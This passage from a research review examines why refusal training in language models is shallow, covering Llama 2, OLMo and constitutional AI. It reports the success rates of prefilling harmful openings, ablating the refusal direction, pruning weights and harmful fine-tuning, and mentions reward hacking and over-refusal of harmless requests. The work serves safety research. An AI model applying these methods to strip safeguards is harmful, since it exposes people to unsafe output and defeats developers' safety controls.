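Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and each $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were fairly close to those of a model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The chat models they tested were among the most carefully aligned open models of their time, so rigorous safety training evidently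 does not guarantee token depth.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can exploit this without changing the weights, by writing the first words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Llama 2's chat model normally gave almost no harmful answers, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer and 56.1% of the time when prefilled with twenty.

Shallow alignment may also help explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates.

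They suggest that something similar happens by accident in harmless fine-tuning. Chat models tend to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many ordinary datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch causes large updates at the first tokens, which may also disturb the refusal openings. Consistent with this, most of the damage came early. Ten updates on a dataset of summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1%, and more than 600 raised it only to 25.5%.

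To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on what they call safety recovery examples. Many of these begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal, producing incoherent text that a human would be unlikely to write. They used 256 harmful requests and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, the model diverged much more from the pretrained model at later token positions, so token depth had increased. The model became only slightly less helpful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

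The share of harmful answers under attack changed as follows:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B's chat model | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
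| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the weakness it targeted and considerably reduced accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. The model still failed more than half the time after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues could not repeat Llama 2's safety training from the beginning, so they added the recovery examples to a finished model. Including them from the start might work better.

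Their other remedy is to penalise changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. This held harmful answers to 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. It could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and controls the training. It doesn't protect downloaded weights, because an attacker can leave the penalty out.

### Why training concentrates on the first words

The training data partly explains this. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers for SFT have no reason to start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers that the model produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, the reward can rarely penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

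*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks at the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each training update moves each weight. It argues that early tokens produce stronger gradients for two reasons. First, fewer steps of computation separate them from the request. Second, they influence every later prediction, so training on the rest of the answer keeps adjusting how the model handles them, whereas a late token affects little beyond its own prediction. The training signal therefore weakens over the course of the answer, and the model's preferences at later positions stay close to those of the pretrained model.

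Bach and colleagues locate incomplete learning by counting "base-favored tokens", to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They found about 45 of these at the first few positions and 35 later on with harmful requests and openings, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting and common words.

This measure is hard to interpret. If the safety-trained model rates a token lower than the pretrained one does, training has already pushed that token down, which looks more like learning than a lack of it. The count was also highest at the early positions, where training had changed the model most. And the pretrained model was Llama 3.1 8B, while the safety-trained one was the chat version of Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

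The tokens seem to matter in practice. When Bach and colleagues penalised them while Llama 3.1 8B was writing, the success rate of short harmful openings fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. When they built the penalty into training, the success rate of longer openings fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama 2, their method was barely better than recovery examples (0.5% against 0.8%). The intervention works, but these results are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it, because suppressing a harmful continuation could help regardless of what caused the weakness.

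Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler account in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to continue whatever it has already begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. After "I'm sorry, but I", a pretrained model already predicts the rest of a refusal, so safety training has little to add there.

The arithmetic of training shows why. The standard loss for a token that the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$. Before the model converts its scores into probabilities, each possible token has a score, and the loss pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of

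$$1 - p$$

If the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% and a later word in the same training example 95%, the push is 0.98 for the first word and 0.05 for the later one. The first word therefore has roughly twenty times as much influence on this score.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. They assume that beyond some position the pretrained model is nearly certain of every next token. If the updates are small enough and there are some limits on how sharply the model can change, SFT and DPO barely change its predictions beyond that position. The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, for which the shortage of harmful openings is probably the better explanation.

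In two pretrained Llama models, however, Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off well short of certainty. They argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the effect is weaker in real models than the theorem describes. This account still seems the more convincing of the two, because it fits the experiment in which pretrained models needed only a refusal opening to produce the rest of a refusal.

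It also implies that a model can go wrong anywhere in an answer, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by interrupting a refusal at a random point with a short harmful passage and letting the model continue. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Training Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings helped less against these interruptions than against harmful openings. With 25 harmful tokens, the failure rate was 3.8% when they came at the start and 18.4% when they came partway through a refusal. With 100 tokens, the rates were 20.9% and 34.3%. When the model was instead trained on interruptions, failures after an interruption fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%, and failures after a harmful opening were about as common as with the first kind of training.

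Token depth is therefore a matter of degree, and a model can have more of it against one kind of disruption than another. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that existing defences, including training for deep alignment, weakened as harmful openings grew longer. But a detector that read the models' activations kept the refusal rate near 100% after 2,500 harmful tokens. The models still represented the harm internally long after they had stopped refusing. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that recognising harm can be separated from refusing.

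The effects of training can also extend well beyond the first tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety. On safety prompts, the trained models diverged strongly from the original model throughout the reasoning and the answer, but they diverged little on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before replying. The change from training was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Training made the reply itself more robust, but overwriting the decision could still make it safer or less safe, so the reply's safety still depended a good deal on that short stretch of text.

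### Whether token depth protects against edits

A model with greater token depth is not necessarily harder to edit. The clearest evidence comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, who gave Llama 3 8B several kinds of additional safety training and attacked each version in two ways. One attack prefilled the answer with harmful text. The other removed the refusal direction from the model's activations as it ran. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

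| Additional training | Harmful opening | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals with the refusal direction randomly switched off | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training Llama 3 to recover from harmful openings made it very resistant to them but left it nearly as vulnerable as before to removal of the refusal direction. Training it to refuse without that direction had the opposite effect. The first result also held in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. After training on harmful openings, these models almost never failed when given one, but removing the refusal direction still worked 80.6% and 77.4% of the time, respectively.

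A likely reason is that a model can use the same internal signal to refuse at the fiftieth token as at the first. Recovery training could teach the model to produce that signal in more situations without giving it a new one. Removing the signal's direction would then stop both early and late refusals. In the earlier example, model A could learn to produce (3, 3) at every position in its answer and still have a stable rank of 1.

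Per-token divergence cannot rule this out, because it compares only what two models predict. It does not measure how many directions or weights produced the predictions, or what else depends on them. It can also rise because of style. Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that were largely formatting and common words, which raised the divergence late in the answer from about 0.5 to 6.

The experiment by Xie and colleagues is limited evidence about weight edits, because both attacks left the weights unchanged and a permanent edit might have somewhat different effects. The near-zero success rates for removing the refusal direction also came from an attack very similar to the one used in training. In Llama 2, the combined training still failed 36.9% of the time. The experiment does still show that a large gain in token depth did little to stop an attack on the refusal direction.

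Greater token depth may give some protection against fine-tuning, which does change the weights. Recovery training made deliberate fine-tuning somewhat less effective, and the method of Bach and colleagues reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning in all four models they tried. But fine-tuning on example answers acts through the same word predictions that token depth describes, so one would expect token depth to help most against this kind of weight change, and less against a direct edit, which need not involve any example answers.

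Token depth also differs from the length of a refusal. Some defences train models to give longer refusals, which changes what follows a refusal's opening, whereas token depth mostly concerns what follows a harmful opening. To test token depth directly, researchers would need to make the same weight edit to two models that differ in little besides token depth, then compare how much each model still refuses and how well it keeps its other abilities.

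## Multi-stage RLHF and what each stage does to refusal

Multi-stage RLHF first trains a model to imitate example refusals, then rewards it for the kinds of answers people prefer. Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders can't tell what each stage changed. The Llama 2 and OLMo families are easier to study. Meta described Llama 2's training in unusual detail in 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data along with copies of the models saved after each stage.

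### Refusals to copy, then answers to compare

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write prompts and answers and the model learns to predict each answer one token at a time. The written answer to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, so SFT makes that refusal more probable. It doesn't teach the model which other answers would be worse. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, annotators wrote 27,540 examples covering helpfulness and safety. The trained model's answers were often about as good as the annotators', so Meta moved effort from writing answers to comparing them.

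To make a comparison, an annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from different versions of the model and picks the better one. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these choices and fitted reward models to them. A reward model is a copy of the chat model that outputs a single score instead of the next word. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the rejected one, the loss is

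$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each. When annotators had called one answer significantly better on safety, the safety model scored that answer higher 94.3% of the time. Across all the safety comparisons, it matched the annotators' choice only 64.5% of the time, because many pairs were close.

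Only 18% of those comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, and people chose the safe answer in all of them because Meta discarded the cases where they had preferred the unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% of the comparisons and unsafe in 35%. From much of the safety data, the reward model therefore learned which of two refusals, or which of two bad answers, people liked better.

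### What the penalty holds in place

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For Llama 2, $R$ came from the safety model if the prompt seemed likely to draw out an unsafe answer or if the safety score was very low. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model.

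The penalty discourages changes to the model's word probabilities. Without it, a model can drift towards strange answers that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty does not apply to changes in the weights or activations themselves, so a model could reorganise how it refuses without being penalised, as long as its predictions stayed the same. Like the reward, the penalty applies only to answers the model writes itself, so it has little influence over how the model would continue a harmful opening that it almost never writes.

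In theory, the model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

So reinforcement learning reweights the answers that the earlier model already gave. Suppose that after SFT a model refuses a request 90% of the time and otherwise complies, and that refusals score $2\beta$ higher. The odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the refusal rate to 98.5%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and the formula describes only behaviour, so the network could still change how it produces those refusals. But the objective doesn't reward spreading them over more directions or weights.

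### DPO as a shortcut

DPO skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the language model can take the reward model's place in the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

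For safety training, $y^+$ is usually a refusal and $y^-$ a harmful answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to make such pairs. The model answers each harmful prompt several times, and the prompt yields a pair only if the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer. Prompts that the model always refuses yield no pairs, so this kind of DPO mostly trains on prompts that the model refuses only some of the time.

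The loss depends only on how far apart the two answers' probabilities are. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that both probabilities can therefore rise or fall together. For example, the loss improves when the harmful answer's probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, even if the refusal's probability also falls from 10% to 5%.

A DPO stage can also meet its training objective without teaching the model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to teach refusal to a small Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO. In one, the model learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The report attributes this to a small dataset and a strong existing tendency to comply. The number of stages in a recipe is therefore a poor measure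 of how much refusal training a model had.

### Repeated rounds

Meta repeated the cycle to produce five versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. Each week it collected new comparisons using the latest model, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the answers it judges change. Up to V4, the model wrote many answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After that, Meta added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on top of this method.

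Later rounds could undo what earlier ones had taught. Meta trained V3 only on answers from V2, and V3 was worse at writing rhymes than previous versions. Meta fixed this by mixing in the best answers from all earlier rounds.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model was trained this way on its own answers. The smaller models were trained on the 70B model's answers, so much of the "RLHF" in Llama 2 7B, which refusal researchers often study, was imitation of the larger model.

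Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated rounds of RLHF can do harm. Developers retrain the reward model on answers the language model writes. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model can learn to write more of them, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In a simulation where the true quality of every answer was known, ordinary iterative RLHF approached the best answer and then drifted away from it.

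Their test on a real language model is less conclusive. They trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 rounds, with and without a correction for this feedback. On questions about common misconceptions, the corrected model won 63% of the comparisons that had a winner. But the correction used the same preference judge that replaced people during training, and a version that didn't use the judge won only 55%. Both versions were compared with ordinary RLHF rather than with the model before training, so the results show that the rounds could have gone better, but not that they made the model worse. None of the questions tested refusal.

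Meta checked Llama 2 for a similar problem using a more general reward model, found none, and suggested that frequent updates might be preventing it. This finding and that of Gauthier and colleagues could both be right, because Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people want, and they trained only the reward model's final layer in their language-model test.

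### What later stages do to refusal rates

The OLMo models are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2's version of this recipe, which used about 940,000 SFT prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

OLMo 2's later training stages had little to do with safety. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for the DPO stage by rating helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. It did not rate harmlessness, so a refusal could be preferred only if it scored well on those four criteria. The reinforcement learning stage drew heavily on mathematics problems.

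A preference stage can evidently change behaviour that nobody was trying to train. OLMo 3's developers made 125,000 of its preference pairs by taking a large model's answer as the preferred one and a much smaller model's as the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the DPO stage more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users, and that these pairs contributed more to the increase than pairs judged by a GPT model did.

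Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers after each stage. The Instruct version replies directly, while the Think version reasons first. The table gives the share of final answers that an AI judge called unsafe on two sets of harmful requests:

| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench (440 requests) | AILuminate (1,200 requests) |
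|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the drop in the unsafe rate. DPO then raised the rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct model's change on SORRY-Bench was about four answers and could be chance, but its unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled.

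The developers also trained several models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without SFT. These models' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench varied widely, from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B. They made several copies of an early pretraining checkpoint and trained each copy on a final 500 million tokens of different text. Every copy then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. In the copy that had finished on ordinary web text, DPO lowered refusals of harmful requests by an average of 32 points across three tests. When the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors, refusals fell by 17 points,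 though neither kind of training was aimed at refusal.

The copy that had finished on text about harmful requests and why they were unsafe lost less, 24 points under DPO and 6 under reinforcement learning. Yet after SFT it had refused no more often than the other copy. So two models can refuse equally often but differ in how well their refusals survive further training, which is roughly what people mean by "deep" refusals.

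However, the difference came from pretraining, not from extra safety stages. The safety text helped much less if other text followed it. The benefit shrank to about half a point in a model already trained on four trillion tokens, where 500 million more is a tiny addition. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests.

### Why more stages might spread refusal

Young's 2025 comparison of edited models suggested that training in several stages makes refusal more distributed. This is plausible because each stage uses a different loss and different data, so it might teach the network to refuse somewhat differently. The penalty in RLHF keeps existing refusals from disappearing while the model learns new ones. After several stages, the network might have several partly separate ways of refusing, and someone editing the weights would have to find them all.

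A later stage, such as training on harmful openings, could teach the network to produce its existing refusal signal more often or more strongly without embedding refusals any deeper.

Llama 2 is evidence against the idea that more training stages embed refusal deeper. It went through SFT and five rounds of RLHF, yet Arditi and colleagues switched off its refusal by removing one direction, and Wei and colleagues disabled most of its refusals by removing about 3% of its weights. Refusal might have been even easier to remove after fewer stages, but five rounds clearly did not spread it enough to prevent either result.

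Two earlier studies suggest why safety training may change so little. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined how DPO makes a model's output less toxic. According to Young's summary, the model kept its capability for toxic text and learned to bypass it.

Jain and colleagues (2024) found that safety tuning minimally changes the MLP weights, steering unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, which is the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two numbers and discards the second has (0, 5) in its null space. Nguyen and colleagues cite this small change as the reason SFT, DPO and similar methods fail.

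If later training only bypasses a capability, an attacker can restore it by removing the bypass. But producing toxic language is a different problem from answering harmful requests, and neither study tested whether adding training stages makes the change larger.

Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods more directly. They compared refusal directions and also measured how much individual attention heads and MLPs contributed to refusal after SFT and after the preference method ORPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most influential component after SFT was a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After ORPO, that head had less than half the effect, and the MLPs' contribution was diffuse. This fits the argument that refusal spreads across components. But in Gemma 2 9B, refusal was spread fairly evenly after either method, and in Qwen3 8B, the MLPs dominated after both.

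Entanglement also seemed to depend more on the model than on the training method. Adding the refusal direction to Llama's activations sharply lowered its score on a general knowledge test after either kind of training, but barely changed Gemma's. Llama could have lost some of those points by refusing to answer. The researchers trained each version directly from the pretrained model, so the experiment compares training objectives rather than numbers of stages, and they did not edit the weights.

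### Why refusals to different requests share a direction

Labunets offers an explanation for why safety training so often ends in a single direction. It starts from the first word of the refusal.

A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for that token. Call the vector for token $k$ $w_k$, and let $p_i(k)$ be the probability that the model gives token $k$ after prompt $i$. If the training example's refusal begins with token $r_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is

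$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + \sum_k p_i(k)\, w_k$$

Training moves the activation towards the vector for the correct first word and away from the average vector for the words the model currently predicts. If the refusals all begin with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector, so refusals to requests that may have little in common, such as one about malware and one about poison, pull the network in much the same direction. The average differs from prompt to prompt and can blur this shared pull. Training also changes the activations only through the weights, so their actual movement depends on how they respond to the weight changes.

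How concentrated the pull is depends on how often refusals repeat the same opening. Write the first tokens of $N$ refusals as the rows of a matrix $E$, with a 1 in the column for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. Labunets proves that its stable rank is

$$\operatorname{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the number of refusals that use the commonest first token and $f_{\max}$ is the share they make up. The proof is short. Each row contains a single 1, so the squares of the entries add up to $N$. Different tokens have separate columns, so no direction can account for more of that sum than the commonest token does.

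If 60 of 80 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 80/60, or 1.33, whether the other 20 share a different first token or each have their own. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset full of "I'm sorry" therefore has little effect on the stable rank. If the 80 refusals are split evenly among eight first tokens, the stable rank is 8.

This result covers only the words the model is trained to predict. The training signal must then pass back through the network to the middle layers, where the refusal direction has its largest effect. If every example passed through the same linear map, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. Even a $\kappa$ of 3 would allow a ninefold change. Real transformer layers also treat each prompt differently, so the theorem gives little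 practical guarantee.

Labunets reports more reassuring measurements. The experiment paired 80 harmful prompts, which OLMo 2 1B had refused with an answer beginning "I", with other refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different openings. Pools with more openings gave the gradients a higher stable rank, from the last layer back to the middle. The stable rank at the middle layer was about twice that at the last layer in every case.

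To test whether these gradients could produce the refusal direction, Labunets gave the finished model one tiny training step on each prompt's first word and recorded how its activations moved. They moved along the refusal direction when the target was a refusal, and the opposite way when it was a compliant answer or a random English word. The movements had about the same stable rank as the refusal signals, but in the middle layer their main axis matched the refusal direction only moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.56.

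This is weaker evidence about how the refusal direction arose than it may seem. The finished model already has such a direction, so any small step that makes the model refuse more would probably use that direction, whatever its origin.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* found that, in three models, a refusal subspace captured 82% to 89% of the squared size of the gradients on harmful examples. These updates also tended to pull borderline harmless requests towards refusal, and this tendency did not steadily decline over five passes through the training data. More training of the same kind seems to keep pushing the model in the same few directions.

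### OLMo 2 after each stage

If later stages spread refusal across more directions, removing one direction should reduce refusal less after each stage. Labunets tested this on the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts. The pretrained model rarely refused. The checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at two later points in reinforcement learning all refused nearly every prompt, so their refusal rates were about the same before the direction was removed.

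Removing a single refusal direction reduced refusals substantially less after SFT alone than after DPO or at either later checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint's refusal direction was already closely aligned with the final model's, and the stable rank of the refusal signals was similar at all four checkpoints. The later stages apparently kept the refusal direction that SFT had created and made the model more dependent on it.

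Labunets warns that the comparison does not isolate the effect of any stage. The checkpoints differ in their objectives, data and number of updates, and each also reflects the training that came before it. The comparison covers only one small model, and the direction came from the same prompts that the test used, which favours the attacker. OLMo 2's preference data also had no harmlessness rating, so the result is better evidence about adding general preference training than about adding several rounds of safety training. It is still evidence against the simple claim that more stages are enough to make refusal harder to remove.

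### Varying how refusals begin

The theory suggests that varying the opening words of refusals is another way to spread refusal. Labunets first tested this without further training, by choosing sets of prompts whose refusals in the dataset began in 1 to 16 different ways. Removing one direction eliminated slightly fewer refusals in sets with a higher stable rank. But the sets also contained different prompts, which could explain some of this effect.

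The other test kept the prompts fixed. Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Each model was trained until it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusal signals had a higher stable rank and removing one direction eliminated fewer refusals. In the two models Labunets tracked throughout training, removing one direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen.

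This is the best evidence in the study that training can make refusal less dependent on one direction, because only the wording of the refusals differed. But the experiment was small, used an already safety-trained model and harmless questions, and considered only an attacker who removes one direction. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

The models were most vulnerable when they had just learned to refuse and became less so as training continued, which gives some support to the idea that more training helps. The experiment therefore compares them near their weakest point, whereas a developer would normally train for longer. But the extra training repeated the same 40 questions within a single SFT stage, so the improvement did not come from a new kind of training and might not carry over to refusals of other requests.

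The mathematics covers only SFT. It might extend to DPO, since Lyu and colleagues proved that SFT and DPO both mostly change the early tokens of an answer, but nobody has worked this out for DPO or RLHF. In the test without further training, OLMo 2's own refusals had much less varied openings than the refusals in the dataset. RLHF and some forms of DPO train on answers that the model writes itself, so these stages may offer less variety than the written examples that came before them. Nobody has tested whether that explains why OLMo 2's refusals became easier to disable after SFT.

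## Constitutional AI and refusals taught with reasons

In Labunets's small experiment, removing one direction eliminated fewer refusals when a model had learned more varied ways to begin them. Constitutional AI might provide such variety because it trains a model to explain its objections instead of giving a stock apology. It also relies on written principles, which could connect refusal to the model's general reasoning.

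### One request through the process

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced constitutional AI in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They also wanted to fix a fault in their earlier RLHF models, which often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasion.

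The process starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an invented app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

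Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of instructions, which they call principles. Each pair has one instruction for criticism and one for revision. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 harmful prompts, picking a principle at random for each round. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

The researchers then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The training examples leave out the original answer, the criticism and the principle, so the wifi example contains only the user's question followed by the objection.

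Reinforcement learning comes next. The fine-tuned model answers each harmful prompt twice, and another language model, the feedback model, reads both answers as options A and B. It also gets a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For the wifi request, one answer might object to the hacking while the other suggests a different app. The feedback model's probabilities for the two options become a label:

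$$p = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. These labels replaced human judgments of harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on both kinds of data and used it as in ordinary RLHF.

In a variant, the feedback model reasons step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually ends by naming one of the answers, so the label is close to 0 or 1. The pairwise loss used in RLHF is lowest for a label $p$ when the score gap between the two answers is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Models trained on near-certain labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

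### The first results and a small replication

The largest models in the 2022 experiments had 52 billion parameters. The constitutional models almost never evaded a question, and crowdworkers judged them more harmless than RLHF models trained with human feedback on harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the constitutional models, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless, while the RLHF models had learned from older ratings that rewarded evasion.

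The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later revisions made only minor improvements. Skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision gave worse results in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones, so large models evidently didn't need to write out a sound reason before producing a good objection.

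In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried constitutional AI on Llama 3 8B, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning and GPT-4o as the feedback model. The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's average score for ordinary conversation dropped by 9.8%. The model also began to repeat cheerful closing lines. Zhang suggested that small models may be unable to improve themselves this way, but also traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the revised answers, so cleaning the data might have fixed much of the repetition.

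### What Anthropic does with its constitution now

Anthropic's constitution now states how Claude should act and why, and the company uses it at several points in training. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic first trains on documents that discuss the constitution and are written to resemble pretraining text. It then uses SFT on answers that apply the constitution to difficult questions, followed by reinforcement learning in a varied set of situations. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

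The process still includes revision. For one dataset, Claude drafts an answer to a user's ethical dilemma, then rewrites it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The documents are a larger change because the model now learns the constitution's content directly, whereas in 2022 the principles appeared only in the instructions that produced the training data.

If constitutional training has deepened refusals in any current models, Claude models are the obvious candidates. But their weights aren't public, so outsiders can't edit them to find out.

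### Are explained refusals more varied?

An explained refusal has to include what is wrong with the particular request, so its wording should vary from one request to the next, whereas a stock apology can open a refusal to almost anything. The revised wifi answer starts with "Hacking", and an answer about theft might start with "Stealing". Labunets's analysis of opening words covers SFT, so it should apply to the stage of constitutional AI that trains on revised answers.

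A constitution can change how a model words its refusals. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used constitutions to give three open-weight models 11 different personalities. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B replied "I can't help with that." A caring version suggested healthier approaches, while a sarcastic one joked that the user must want to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. These differences are between models, and Maiya and colleagues did not measure whether a single model varies its refusals from request to request.

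Reinforcement learning could also reduce the variety again. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to most of the harmful prompts. In one of Zhang's examples, about bank robbers, GPT-4o chose an answer that opened with "I'm sorry" over one that explained why robbery is serious. One example is weak evidence about the whole dataset, but it shows that a feedback model can prefer the stock refusal.

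"It's important to note" can also become a stock opening. If half of all refusals began with "It", the stable rank of the first words would be only 2. Constitutional AI probably produces more varied refusals than older RLHF, but nobody seems to have measured how often each opening occurs or compared the resulting refusal directions.

### Does refusal depend on reasoning?

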